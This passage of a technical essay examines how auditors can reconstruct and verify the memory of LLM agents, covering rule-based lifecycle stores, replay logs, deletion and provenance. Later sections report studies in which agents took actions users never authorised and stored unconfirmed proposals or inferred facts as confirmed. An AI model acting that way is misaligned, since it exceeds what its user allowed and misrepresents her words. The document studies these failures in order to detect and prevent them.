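In one of the paper's examples, the store contains *user has_pet "cat named Whiskers"*, and the user writes, "My cat died." The extractor returns *user died "cat named Whiskers"*. Read literally, this means the user died, but a rule treats *died* as a negation, compares the two values and issues a decision to retract the *has_pet* fact. The system then discards the extracted fact, so no lasting entry about the death remains.

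The example depends on the extractor supplying the name Whiskers, which the message doesn't contain. Sultan and colleagues describe the extractor's input as a snippet of conversation, without the stored facts. If nothing else in the snippet names the cat, the extractor might return only "cat", which has a similarity of less than 0.3 to "cat named Whiskers". The rule would then find no match, and the stored fact about Whiskers would stay active.

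Suppose everything works, and a month later an auditor wants to know why the assistant has stopped mentioning the cat. The *has_pet* row still exists, because NeuSymMS marks facts as inactive instead of deleting them. Its source text presumably comes from the message that introduced Whiskers. The words "My cat died" were the source text for the discarded candidate, which never became a row.

Several other histories would leave the same row. The user might have given Whiskers away or lost him, or she might have got a dog, if *has_pet* allows only one value. Somebody might have removed the entry by hand, if that also just changes the flag. The auditor can rule out the background job, because it acts only on short-term facts and the classification rules treat pets as personal and send them to long-term memory. The row also lacks the date of the change. At best, the time of last access shows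 that the fact was still active then.

If the platform keeps its chat logs, an auditor could probably answer the question in seconds by searching them for "cat", without using the lifecycle rules.

### What happens to the reason

The reason existed briefly, because an engine-decision has a field for it. Sultan and colleagues argue that these reason fields give each decision an explicit justification, and that CLIPS produces rule traces that people can inspect for debugging and audit. They do not say that the system saves the reasons or the traces. The published table of facts has no column for a reason, and the paper describes no separate table for decisions.

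CLIPS doesn't display rule firings by default, at least according to an older manual. A programmer has to turn on this trace with the *watch* command. Each line gives the name of the rule and the facts that matched it, but identifies those facts by temporary numbers such as f-3. A saved trace would therefore need a key linking these numbers to database rows. Engine-decisions would need one too, because they identify a fact by an integer, whereas the table uses long unique identifiers.

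These gaps would not be hard to fix. NeuSymMS runs CLIPS through a Python library, and clipspy's *CLIPS Python bindings* (2025) shows how to send the engine's output to an ordinary timestamped log. *CLIPS Python bindings via CFFI* describes clipspyx, a fork of the library with optional tracing that records each rule firing, including the rule's name, the facts that matched and the facts it produced. Such a record is close to a justification in the textbook sense. If NeuSymMS saved these records with the source messages, the auditor could find out what happened to Whiskers without searching the chat log. The weakness is in the record the paper describes, and other rule-governed stores need not share it.

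The table compares the published record with what an auditor might ask about the Meta entry. Sultan and colleagues call their schema simplified, so the table in the working system may have more columns.

| Question about the Meta entry | What the published design provides |
|---|---|
| What did the system store? | Subject, relation, value and category |
| Is it current? | An active flag |
| What words did it come from? | A source text field, but no link to a particular message |
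| When did the system store it? | A creation time, mentioned in the text but absent from the schema |
| When did it stop being current? | No field |
| Which fact replaced it? | No field |
| Which rule retired it, and why? | A reason in the engine-decision, with no sign that the system keeps it |
| Which version of the rules applied? | No field |

An auditor can fill some of these gaps by inference. If the Google row has the same subject and relation and a creation time in June, it very likely replaced the Meta row, and its creation time gives the date of the change. This is better than the 2025 version of Mem0, in which a deletion could remove the old value. The inference is weaker if the user returns to Meta in September. The system might create a third row or reactivate the first one, and reactivation would leave no trace of the months in between. The auditor can't make this kind of inference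 about the cat, because that row has no successor.

### Failures and edits

If CLIPS encounters an error, the system can store the candidates as short-term facts without running the rules, which keeps the service going. The store can therefore contain facts that the system never checked against the lifecycle rules, and the published schema has no field to mark them.

If the fallback had handled the June message, Meta and Google would both be active. A second mention of Google might not fix this, because the exact-duplicate filter could discard the new candidate before the supersession rule compared it with Meta. The confidence filter is also a rule, so candidates below 0.3 might be stored too. In the cat example, *user died "cat named Whiskers"* would be stored as a fact and could then be included in the prompt of an assistant talking to the user.

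A careful auditor might notice when the fallback has handled a personal fact. The rules send personal facts straight to long-term memory, so a *works_at* fact in short-term memory suggests that the fallback put it there. After three accesses, promotion would move the fact to long-term memory and remove this evidence.

Users can also edit single facts or clear them all on the settings page, which gives the system a good claim to being inspectable. A user who finds *user died "cat named Whiskers"* can delete it without knowing anything about CLIPS. But an edit may break the link between a fact and its source. If the user changes "Meta" to "Google" and the system overwrites the value in place, the row will have the new employer beside an old message about Meta.

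Sultan and colleagues write that all such edits pass through "audited REST endpoints", meaning web interfaces that keep some record of requests. They don't say whether that record includes the old value, or whether changes made by the rules are audited. Administrators can configure the classification and retention policies, so a replay would also need the policies' old settings.

### The evidence so far and the planned evaluation

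The paper describes the design in enough detail for a competent programmer to build something similar, with field names, thresholds and examples worked through by hand, but it reports no measurements. Sultan and colleagues also report that NeuSymMS runs in production inside Nexa, a commercial platform for agents, and the thresholds come from that deployment. They give no figures from it on how often the rules fire, how often the fallback takes over or how many retractions are wrong. Their claims about speed, cost, trust and regulatory compliance therefore have no data behind them, though the claims about speed and cost are plausible for a small set of rules on a local machine.

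The evaluation plan for NeuSymMS names four benchmarks of long-term memory: LoCoMo, LongMemEval, AMA-Bench and MemoryArena. It would keep the language model fixed, so that any difference in scores comes from the memory. It would also compare users' experience and agents' performance with and without NeuSymMS. Possible comparison systems include Mem0, MemGPT, several graph-based memories and a system that controls which facts enter the store.

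The most useful part of the plan for this question is a direct comparison of how well these systems handle contradictions, because it could show whether the latest-value rule retires the right facts. However, the comparison omits plain transcript search and simple running summaries, two of the three approaches that Sultan and colleagues say NeuSymMS improves on. Even the full plan would therefore not test those two claims.

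## What fixed rules let an auditor reconstruct

The argument for rules rests partly on the premise that they make every change to a memory explainable. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, reports a panel's version of this premise, that symbolic memory is explainable but the memory in a model's parameters is not.

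A fixed rule is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. An auditor can rerun the rule on the recorded inputs and check that the result matches what the system stored. She can also change one input and see what the rule would have done. Both checks work only if the system kept the inputs. They don't show why anyone thought the rule was a good one.

### The replay function

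Suppose a store numbers every event that affects it. Its state after event *n* is

*S*ₙ = F(*S*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ, *τ*ₙ, *v*ₙ)

Here *S*₀ is an empty memory. The event *e*ₙ is either a batch of candidate facts from the extractor or a read, in which the system fetches stored facts for a prompt. *τ*ₙ is the clock time, *v*ₙ is the version of the rules and settings in force, and F applies the rules. To rebuild the memory as it stood on 10 June, the auditor applies F to each event up to that date. F contains no language model, because the log already holds the extractor's output.

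If one of these records is missing, replay still produces a state, but that state may never have existed. The examples use NeuSymMS's rules.

| Missing record | What replay can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Candidate facts | The auditor has to run the extractor again. It might write *employed_by Meta* where it wrote *works_at Meta* in March, so the June fact no longer replaces it and both stay active |
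| Rule version | If an administrator has since decided that *has_pet* takes only one value, replay removes a cat that the system kept |
| Clock times | Months of events go by in a second, so no short-term fact reaches the age of 24 hours and none expires |
| Reads | Every access count stays at zero, so short-term facts that the system promoted expire after a day |

User edits, clean-up jobs and failures of the rule engine belong in the log too, since each can change what the memory holds.

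An auditor needs the saved candidates even when the random seed is fixed. *SenWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator for generating test data, explains that the seed controls the simulator's own random choices but not an outside model's version, sampling or retries. The simulator also saves its full state at each step, so an auditor can compare a replay with the saved states.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source agent framework that computes its whole working state from an append-only log. Code that reacts to events must take times and identifiers from the log or the framework, and must not read the system clock or generate random numbers itself. Nothing enforces this in advance. The default "permissive" replay reissues the recorded events, so it does not detect code that reads the clock. A "strict" replay runs the code again and stops at the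 first event that differs from the recorded one, so only a strict replay is good evidence that the rules produced the recorded state.

ActiveGraph also saves each model response under a hash of the full request so that it can replay the call. Nakajima ran the bundled demonstration, an investment research task with 103 model calls and 671 events, and got byte-identical logs from two runs that used saved responses.

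Unlike a model, fixed rules give an auditor a definite answer about what would have happened with a different input. Suppose she asks whether the Meta entry would have stayed if the extractor had given the Google fact a confidence of 0.2. She can change the number and apply NeuSymMS's rules, which show that Meta would have stayed because the confidence filter would have discarded the Google fact. If a model had made the decision, there would be no saved response to the changed request. She would have to call the model again, if the provider still offered it, and would get only one sample of what it might have done.

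Replay experiments should not be mistaken for the original history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an event created during a replay identify both the event it supersedes and the replay that produced it.

### Promotion by access count

In NeuSymMS, a short-term fact becomes long-term after three accesses. The published table of facts stores the number of accesses and the time of the last one, but no list of individual accesses.

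Suppose the extractor stores *user preparing_for Boston talk* as a short-term fact on 10 June. In July the row is marked long-term, with seven accesses, the last on 30 June. An auditor can't tell from this row alone when the fact became long-term. If the system read the fact six times on 10 June and once on 30 June, the fact became long-term on the first day. If the system read it once on 10 June, which was enough to prevent expiry, and six times on 30 June, the fact stayed short-term for nearly three weeks.

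This matters if the auditor is investigating an answer from 12 June. Long-term facts go into the prompt first, so if the user had more facts than the prompt allows, the date of promotion may determine whether the prompt included the Boston talk.

The auditor might be able to work out which facts were read without a list of reads. NeuSymMS ignores the user's question when it reads facts, so if a fact counts as accessed whenever it appears in the prompt, a record of every turn in the conversation would be nearly enough to recompute the access counts. She would also need to know the limit in force and which turns ran without memory, because the agent continues when loading the facts fails. One turn missing from the record could cause errors in later reconstructed reads, since access counts influence which facts the system reads next. A system that searches for relevant facts would be harder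 to replay, because the auditor would need each query and the search index as it stood at the time.

Other designs depend even more on reads. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory that reorganises the links between its items after each retrieval, so even a question that contains no new information can change the memory. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for scientific agents, gives an example of a suitable log. It puts access and retrieval events in the same ordered sequence as writes, and a fixed program compiles the state from that sequence.

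Recomputing the memory is also easier than recomputing what the agent did with it. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a robot control system with logs that support reconstructing a task's progress. But replaying a model's decisions exactly also requires the original context, the available options, the configuration, the outputs and any randomness, and the system does not yet capture all of these everywhere.

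### Two designs built for replay

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent that keeps ten kinds of record, including facts, tasks, emails and past problems, in append-only files. In normal operation the system never changes or deletes a record, and it derives the current state by replaying the operations in order. A separate log records each model call, tool call and safety decision.

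A fact's confidence falls with age according to

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *c*₀ is the original confidence, *t* is the fact's age and *h* is a half-life of 30 days by default. The system calculates this when it reads the fact, so the clock matters. A fact stored on 11 May with a confidence of 0.8 had 0.4 on 10 June. An auditor who replays the files on 10 July and forgets to set the clock back will get 0.2.

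One of Springdrift's clean-up rules keeps the value with the higher confidence when two facts share a key. Suppose the Meta fact had a confidence of 0.95 in March and the Google fact had 0.9 when it arrived 90 days later. The rule keeps Meta if it compares the original figures, but Google if it compares the decayed ones, because Meta's confidence has dropped to about 0.12 by then. Both versions are deterministic, but the auditor still has to know which one the code uses.

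A full replay of the files can also show more than the agent was able to find. By default, Springdrift loads the last 30 days of records into a fast index when it starts, and its memory tools search that index. If the index is not running, the tools read the files directly. To establish what the agent could have recalled on a given day, an auditor therefore needs to know when Springdrift last restarted and whether the index was running.

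Brady's evidence comes from one agent with one operator over 23 days. In the main demonstration, Brady uses only the logs to follow a single 56-second cycle on 28 March through six model calls and five tool calls. Brady says the agent was diagnosing a bug in its own infrastructure, but the paper elsewhere dates that episode to 15 March. The example shows that the logs contain enough to follow at least one decision. It does not test replay, which would mean rebuilding an earlier state and comparing it with a copy saved at the time. Springdrift's regular git backups should make such a comparison fairly easy. The deployment was also too short for any record to drop out of a 30-day window.

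*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested recomputation more directly, though for a much narrower kind of memory. Its program turns a robot's log of attempts into a table of lessons. In the paper's example, a robot fails three times to grasp a glass cup with 15 newtons of force and succeeds twelve times with 25. The program groups the attempts by skill, object and environment, counts the outcomes, and stores a recommendation of 25 newtons with a confidence of 0.83 and a count of 15 observations.

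Each recommendation also includes the rule version and the ID of the last event that contributed to it. After each pass, the program logs the range of events it processed. A reviewer who wonders why the robot uses 25 newtons can go back to those events and count.

The test used 1,000 synthetic grasps, of which 800 succeeded, and the program correctly produced one fact with a success rate of 0.8. A second pass over the same database left the output byte-for-byte identical, but it recomputed nothing, because each pass reads only events that arrived after the previous one and there were no new events. A stronger test put the same 1,000 events into a new database in shuffled order, so the program had to compute everything again. Its output matched except for the order of the source identifiers.

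This result won't carry over to supersession, because a rule that keeps the latest value, unlike a count, depends on the order in which messages are processed. If the store processes the June message before the March one, it will end up with the older value, that the user works at Meta. A store with such a rule has to record the order of events reliably, especially if several agents write to it at once.

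The program is reproducible partly because it uses only structured fields, such as the force and the outcome, and skips events that contain only free text. Qin and colleagues put off a version that uses a language model because two passes over the same events might produce different facts, and nobody could inspect the rule behind them. They would first want a signed record of the model and prompt used to produce each fact, human approval, a closed list of fact types, and a comparison with the deterministic output. The current program can also lose reproducibility if the system prunes old events to save space.

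### Fortunate Recall's named terms

A memory built from conversation needs a language model somewhere. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, have a model label each fact and then apply fixed formulas to the labels. The labels include a category *c*, which is one of ten types of personal fact or "other", and a slot key, which identifies what the fact is a value of, such as the user's current city. Each fact also has a lifecycle state *ξ* (active, superseded, expired or retracted) and, where relevant, the date *h* of an event. The score of a fact *e* for a query *q* at time *t* is

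ℓ = *βσ* + log *ρ*(*c*, *q*) − *λ*ᶜΔ*t* + log *V*(*t*, *h*) + log Ω(*e*) + log *M*(*ξ*, *q*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *βσ* | Similarity in meaning between the fact and the query, times a weight |
| log *ρ*(*c*, *q*) | How well the fact's category suits this kind of question |
| −*λ*ᶜΔ*t* | A penalty for age, at a rate that depends on the category |
| log *V*(*t*, *h*) | An adjustment for dated events, which matter more as they approach and less once they have passed |
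| log Ω(*e*) | A penalty if a later fact has replaced this one in the same slot |
| log *M*(*ξ*, *q*) | Zero if the fact's state suits the question; otherwise minus infinity, which excludes the fact |

Each reason for an entry's rank has its own number, so if the Meta entry ranks low in July, an auditor can tell whether that is because of its age or because the Google entry took its slot.

The score explains less of the working system than this suggests. Mullick and Tüzün write in their appendix that the formula serves "only as an interpretation device", and that the system itself evaluates lifecycle rules. A small language model also chooses 20 candidates before the formulas run, so a fact can be missing for a reason that none of the terms covers. Facts that come up often decay more slowly, so an auditor still needs a history of mentions and reads.

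Mullick and Tüzün also prove that similarity and age alone cannot identify a superseded fact. Suppose a search finds a 30-day-old fact with a similarity of 0.96 to the query and a one-day-old fact with a similarity of 0.94. In one history, the user has moved from Meta to Google, so the newer fact should come first. In the other, the user still works at Meta and the newer fact is about her sister's job at Google, so the older fact should come first. A formula that uses only similarity and age has the same four inputs in both histories, so it must return the same order, which is wrong in one of them. If the two histories are equally likely, the formula is wrong at least half the time.

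This proof is a strong argument against relying on an embedding index that ranks recent items higher. Such an index lacks a record that one fact replaced another, but a model could write that record, so the proof doesn't favour rules over models. It also doesn't apply to a model that reads the two messages, since their words contain much more information than the two scores.

The age penalty shows how much can depend on a label. If a category has a half-life of *H* days, its decay rate is ln 2 / *H*. Suppose the user said 12 days ago that she is a vegetarian. Under "Preferences & Habits", with a half-life of six days, the penalty is 12 × ln 2 / 6 = 1.39. Under "Identity & Self-Concept", with a half-life of 19 days, it is 12 × ln 2 / 19 = 0.44. The scores are logarithms, so the difference of 0.95 corresponds to a factor of *e*^0.95, or about 2.6. Other things being equal, the fact counts 2.6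 times as much if the model decides that being a vegetarian is part of who she is. (The system can also divide a fact between categories, which gives something in between.)

Anyone can check that arithmetic by hand. But a language model chose the category, and nothing in the formula explains its choice.

Mullick and Tüzün compared the system's labels for 200 facts with those of three language models acting as judges. At least two judges agreed on 188 of the facts, and the system's label matched theirs on 70.7% of those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. No human checked the labels. When the system labelled a fact as identity, the judges usually agreed, but it gave that label to only 42% of the facts the judges labelled identity. Most of the other categories decay faster, so many of the identity facts it missed probably faded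 sooner than the design intended.

Wrong slot keys changed the retrieval results more than wrong category labels did. When Mullick and Tüzün corrupted 10% of the category labels, the overlap between the old and new top-ten results was 0.917, where 1 means identical. When they wrongly merged 10% of the slot keys, it fell to 0.764. On the BEAM benchmark's questions about updated facts, the full system got 33 of 70 right, while a version with the lifecycle rules switched off got 43. In 10 of the 12 cases where the two disagreed, a slot key was too broad and supersession had retired the current value. The rule had worked as written in those cases, and an auditor could have replayed each error exactly.

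Mullick and Tüzün then tested what the categories contribute by removing them and everything that depended on them. This left three rules: supersession by slot, expiry by date, and the masking of retracted facts. On their own benchmark of 516 questions, the number of correct answers did not change significantly, but the rate of confabulation, in which the answering model asserts something without good grounds, rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The reduced version also lost some search features, so the categories may not account for the whole difference. On BEAM, the categories reduced confabulated answers from 84 to 72 in one run but only from 76 to 75 in another, so Mullick and Tüzün do not claim that this benefit replicates.

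The three simple rules that accounted for the system's correctness are also the easiest to explain, which is fairly encouraging for an auditor. But they still rely on a model to supply slot keys and dates and to detect retractions. Retractions are a weak point, since the system detected only 19 of the 40 in the test conversations.

### Lessons from expert systems

Programmers have tried before to make systems understandable by building them from rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and could display the rules behind its advice. Clancey found, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, that the rules left out much of what a person needed to understand them. They reflected the reasons that the people who wrote them had for choosing conditions and putting them in a certain order, but did not state those reasons.

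One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, because it can stain developing teeth. Clancey recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that in 1975 he wrote an essay asking why such a simple rule was so difficult to understand. A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to decide whether to accept the risk in an emergency. By 1993 Clancey thought that an explanation of this kind helps people to interpret later why somebody wrote the rule, and to improve it, but he no longer thought that it could prove the rule correct.

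Like the tetracycline rule, one of the rules in Fortunate Recall doesn't include the reason for it. The rule gives facts about identity a half-life of 19 days, which seems absurdly short for a person's nationality. Mullick and Tüzün started with a half-life of about 289 days, but found that identity facts took 307 of the 480 places in the top-five results, whatever the question. They shortened the half-life to make room for other facts. An auditor reading only the rule would probably take 19 days as an estimate of how long identity facts stay true.

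Large rule sets can also be hard to audit because their rules keep changing. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure its computers. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It performed well but became increasingly difficult to change, and the company developed a new rule language to rewrite it in. An auditor would have needed the right version of thousands of rules before interpreting them.

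Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

One reply is that memory needs far fewer rules than medicine or computer configuration. NeuSymMS has nine categories and a few thresholds. The program by Qin and colleagues has about 1,040 lines of Python and four kinds of fact. Fortunate Recall has 11 categories with three main numbers each. A competent engineer could read any of these in about a day.

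The reply is right when the store covers a limited set of relations and only a few rules act on any one fact. It becomes less convincing as the list of relations grows. An extractor can create new relation names, and somebody has to decide whether each one takes one value or several. If a platform lets every customer set its own retention policy, an auditor may face hundreds of small rule sets, each with its own history. The number of rules that acted on the fact in question probably predicts the difficulty of an audit better than the total number of rules.

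Clancey's problem can affect even a small rule set, because his tetracycline example involved a single rule. Formal proof doesn't solve it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that a certain agent architecture records every decision about its shared state and preserves the conditions its designers declare. The system will enforce a declared condition even if it doesn't match the real policy. The practical remedy is to store a reason and a few test cases beside each rule and threshold, as good engineering teams do for other code.

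### Replay and deletion

Suppose the user asks the assistant in July to forget that she ever worked at Meta. The log that lets an auditor reconstruct March still contains that fact. In Sterling's architecture, the log is a ledger from which nobody ever removes data, and the proofs don't cover its confidentiality. Brady keeps Springdrift's records in a git repository, which an operator can copy to another machine. Deleting the Meta line from the current file would leave it in earlier versions and in any copies.

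The usual compromise is a tombstone, a record that stands in for something deleted. The word covers two practices. In one, the system adds an entry marking fact 17 as no longer valid, and replay skips the fact from then on. This hides the fact without erasing it, because the original text is still in the log. In the other, the system wipes the content of fact 17 and leaves only its number, its dates and a note that the user requested deletion.

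Wiping the content satisfies the user much better but limits replay. If the log saved the decision, the auditor can still see that fact 17 existed from March and that fact 42, the job at Google, replaced it in June. But she can't check that decision by rerunning the supersession rule, because one of the two values is gone. A system that expects deletion requests should therefore save the outcome of each rule as well as its inputs. Even then, an entry such as "employer, deleted" may reveal more than the user would like.

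Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain of hashes. Designers can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. But anyone can hash a list of well-known employers and find the one that matches, which reveals the deleted name. To prevent this, the system needs to hash the text together with a random value and destroy both on deletion. Designers can also encrypt each fact with its own key and destroy the key when asked to delete the fact.

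Neither method helps with other copies, and good record-keeping creates many of them. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory that saves snapshots of its whole contents, so that a user can return it to an earlier version without replaying the entire log. After a rollback, the agent behaves as if the later facts did not exist, but the log still contains them. In ActiveGraph, the saved model requests would include every prompt that mentioned Meta. A log of reads is easier to clean if it lists facts by number instead of repeating their text, but replaying the agent's answers exactly requires the full prompts.

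Deletion also affects conclusions the system has drawn from many events. Suppose an assistant has counted 15 vegetarian meals and stored that the user usually eats vegetarian food, and the user then deletes one of the 15 conversations. If the stored count stays at 15, replaying the log no longer reproduces it. If the system recomputes the count as 14, the memory matches the log again, but the auditor can no longer recover the count the agent relied on last week unless the system also kept the old value.

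## Whether a stored fact follows from its source

A stored fact can have a link to a real message and a full record of every rule that handled it, and still be something the user never said. The NeuSymMS paper contains an example, apparently by accident, because Sultan and colleagues use it to show the system working as intended.

The user writes, "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View", and adds that she knows two programming languages. The store already records that she works at Meta and lives in Menlo Park, a few miles from Mountain View. The extractor returns four facts from the message: she works at Google (confidence 0.95), lives in Mountain View (0.85), and speaks Python and Go (0.9 each). The rules then retire the facts about Meta and Menlo Park.

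But the message only gives the location of her job, not her home. According to the City of Mountain View's *Landscape Assessment* (2023), only 9% of the people who worked in the city in 2019 also lived there, so the inference would usually be wrong even if the system had no other information about her. In this case, it already had a stored home for her within easy commuting distance.

The table follows the new home through the rules.

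| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | 0.85 with the minimum of 0.3 | Keep the candidate |
| Duplicate filter | The candidate with the active facts | No duplicate |
| Classification | The relation *lives_in* with a list of patterns | Personal |
| Conflict check | "Mountain View" with "Menlo Park" | Different places |
| Latest value wins | *lives_in*, which takes only one value | Retire Menlo Park and store Mountain View as long-term |

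Every rule fired correctly, and an auditor could replay the sequence and get the same result each time. The mistake happened before the first rule fired, when the extractor recorded the city of an office as the city of a home. The rules could not catch it because they don't take the message as input. A check like the one in LEDGER, which looks for a stored value in its source, would also miss it because the words "Mountain View" are in the message.

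The rules also made the mistake worse, because supersession left the false home as the only active one. A store that only added facts, as Mem0 has done since April 2026, would have held both the true home and the false one. NeuSymMS keeps inactive rows, so a person who notices the error can restore Menlo Park, but the agent will use Mountain View until then.

Raising the minimum confidence to 0.9 would have excluded the false home and kept the other three facts. It would also have kept the new home in the paper's Toronto example, where the user does say that she moved and the extractor gave the new home 0.95. But two examples chosen by the designers are very little evidence that the scores can be trusted in general.

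### Checking memories against the wider history

Liu and Zhao measured how often models write memories that the conversation doesn't support. They applied their auditing method, DerivAudit, to 400 unedited memories, half from each of two collections of long conversations (LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium).

The method first splits a memory into "obligations", which are all the things that have to be true for the memory as a whole to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move and a new job, both of which must actually have happened, and the job must have been the reason for the move. If *O*(*m*) is the set of obligations in memory *m*, and *E* is the evidence, then

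*Y*(*m*, *E*) = 1 if *E* supports every *o* in *O*(*m*), and 0 otherwise.

Liu and Zhao judged each memory twice. The first judgement used only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second also used up to 12 passages that a keyword search found elsewhere in the conversation, all from before the model wrote the memory.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited passages | 53.5% | 47.0% |
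| Cited passages insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported once the wider history was included | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Most of the memories that looked unsupported were therefore true to the conversation but badly cited, so an auditor who relies on provenance links would wrongly suspect many good memories. Another 17–21% of all memories stayed unsupported after the search, and the auditor would be right to suspect those.

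She would also miss some bad ones. In one conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin, and elsewhere he says he has been playing the piano for about four months. The memory reads, "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". The cited passages appeared to support this, and only the wider history showed that the four months referred to the piano.

Other errors changed the status of an event. Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was already building it. A man had modified his car's engine and suspension and was "learning about" modifications to its body, but the memory listed all three as done.

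In this study, two model instances labelled each memory separately, and a third settled disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample. Because a keyword search can miss evidence, Liu and Zhao left some cases unresolved instead of calling them unsupported.

The memories were sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to NeuSymMS. A triple such as *user lives_in Boston* can't include "because of the new job", which rules out some false connections. But it also can't include "hopes to" unless the extractor picks a relation that expresses it, so plans could be stored as accomplished facts at least as easily as they are in sentences. Short extracted entries also had a substantial error rate in a different test on HaluMem. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) reports that Mem0 and MemOS, another memory system,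 each scored about 86% for the accuracy of what they stored, even though MemOS captured 85% of the facts it should have and Mem0 only 43%.

One remedy is to have a second model check each memory before the system stores it. Liu and Zhao tried this on the 391 memories with clear labels, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. The results below are for their most thorough check, in which the second model saw the wider history and a list of the obligations.

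| Checking model | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 97.4% |

With no check, 20% of the stored memories would be unsupported. Gemma, the best of the three models at rejecting unsupported memories, would reduce this to about 14%, but would also reject 19 good memories. Llama would reduce it to about 18%. Today's strongest models would probably do better than these three, but they would cost more, and Sultan and colleagues present low cost as one of the main advantages of their design.

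### Evidence spread over several messages

Showing the checkers more of the conversation didn't reliably help them reject unsupported memories. Before Liu and Zhao added the list of obligations, the wider history raised the share of unsupported memories that Gemma admitted from 66.7% to 76.9%, and Llama's share from 83.3% to 89.7%.

Suppose the user had written in May, "The Castro Street flat is the one in Mountain View", and in June, "I've moved into the Castro Street flat." Together these messages support the memory that she lives in Mountain View, but neither does alone. A checker that requires one passage to support the whole memory would reject it. Liu and Zhao prove a general version of this point. Of the 107 LoCoMo memories that were supported by the passages they cited, 25 needed several passages together.

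Now suppose her May message was "I'd like to leave Menlo Park when my lease ends", and her June message was the one about the job at Google. A model might write, "She moved to Mountain View for her new job." Both messages are relevant and make the story plausible, but neither reports a move. A checker that combines passages, as it must to accept the Castro Street memory, may accept this one too. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox, because valid memories often need evidence from several places, which also makes invalid ones harder to reject.

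The test used 70 sets of examples, each with a valid and an invalid memory, and with the evidence either close together or spread out. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid memories if asked for an overall judgement, and 11.4% if given the obligations.

Qwen accepted the invalid memories because of the content of the plausible passages, not the length of the text. Liu and Zhao replaced those passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, in the same positions, and left the memories unchanged. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, depending on the checking method. A person who reads the messages about the lease and the job might fill the gap in the same way, but Liu and Zhao tested only models.

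### Who said it

A memory can also accurately record what someone said without recording who said it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The user lives in Seattle". An agent may update the user's profile if she said this herself, but not if a third party reported it and she never confirmed it. If the system stores only the sentence, nobody can tell afterwards which of these happened.

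AuthMem-Bench is a benchmark of 350 pairs of conversations based on customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact or makes a decision. In the other, the same content comes only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. Both versions later include the same request, which can be completed only with that content, so the agent should act in the first version but not in the second.

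Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from systems such as Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of the claims.

The count of 48 is a poor guide to frequency, which varied a lot. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with the source properly preserved, and stored 17.8% with too much authority. About two-thirds of the claims they stored were therefore given too much authority. The worst combination gave too much authority to 44.3% of all such claims, including those it left out.

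The next test supplied the memory directly and varied what came with it. The figures are averages over seven models.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The fact and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The fact in a sentence that also described its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
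| The fact and a structured authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The sentence describing the source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the fact alone, agents acted about equally often whether or not they had authority to. The general warning made them act less often in both situations, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. Describing the source in prose helped a little, and the structured label helped by far the most.

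Those labels were correct by design, but in the last test a model had to work them out. It identified the message that mainly supported each memory, and a fixed rule then labelled the memory "authorized" if the speaker was the user, "attested" if it was the assistant and "unendorsed" if it was a tool. Without labels, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of the 350 cases (16.9%). With the predicted labels, it took none and completed 140 authorised actions instead of 139. Part of the data had been used to choose the models, but prohibited actions also fell from ten to none on the 70 pairs kept separate.

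This is strong evidence for pairing a structured field with a fixed rule. A model-managed list of facts could include the same field, so the field doesn't require a rule-governed store. NeuSymMS, as published, has no such field. Its scope tag records whom a fact is about, and its source text doesn't identify the speaker.

The label would not have caught the mistake about Mountain View either. The user wrote the message herself, so the rule would very likely have marked her supposed new home as "authorized".

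Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found a similar loss in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. For example, an assistant might propose to decline all future sales pitches, and the user might change the subject without answering. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases, depending on the agent and model.

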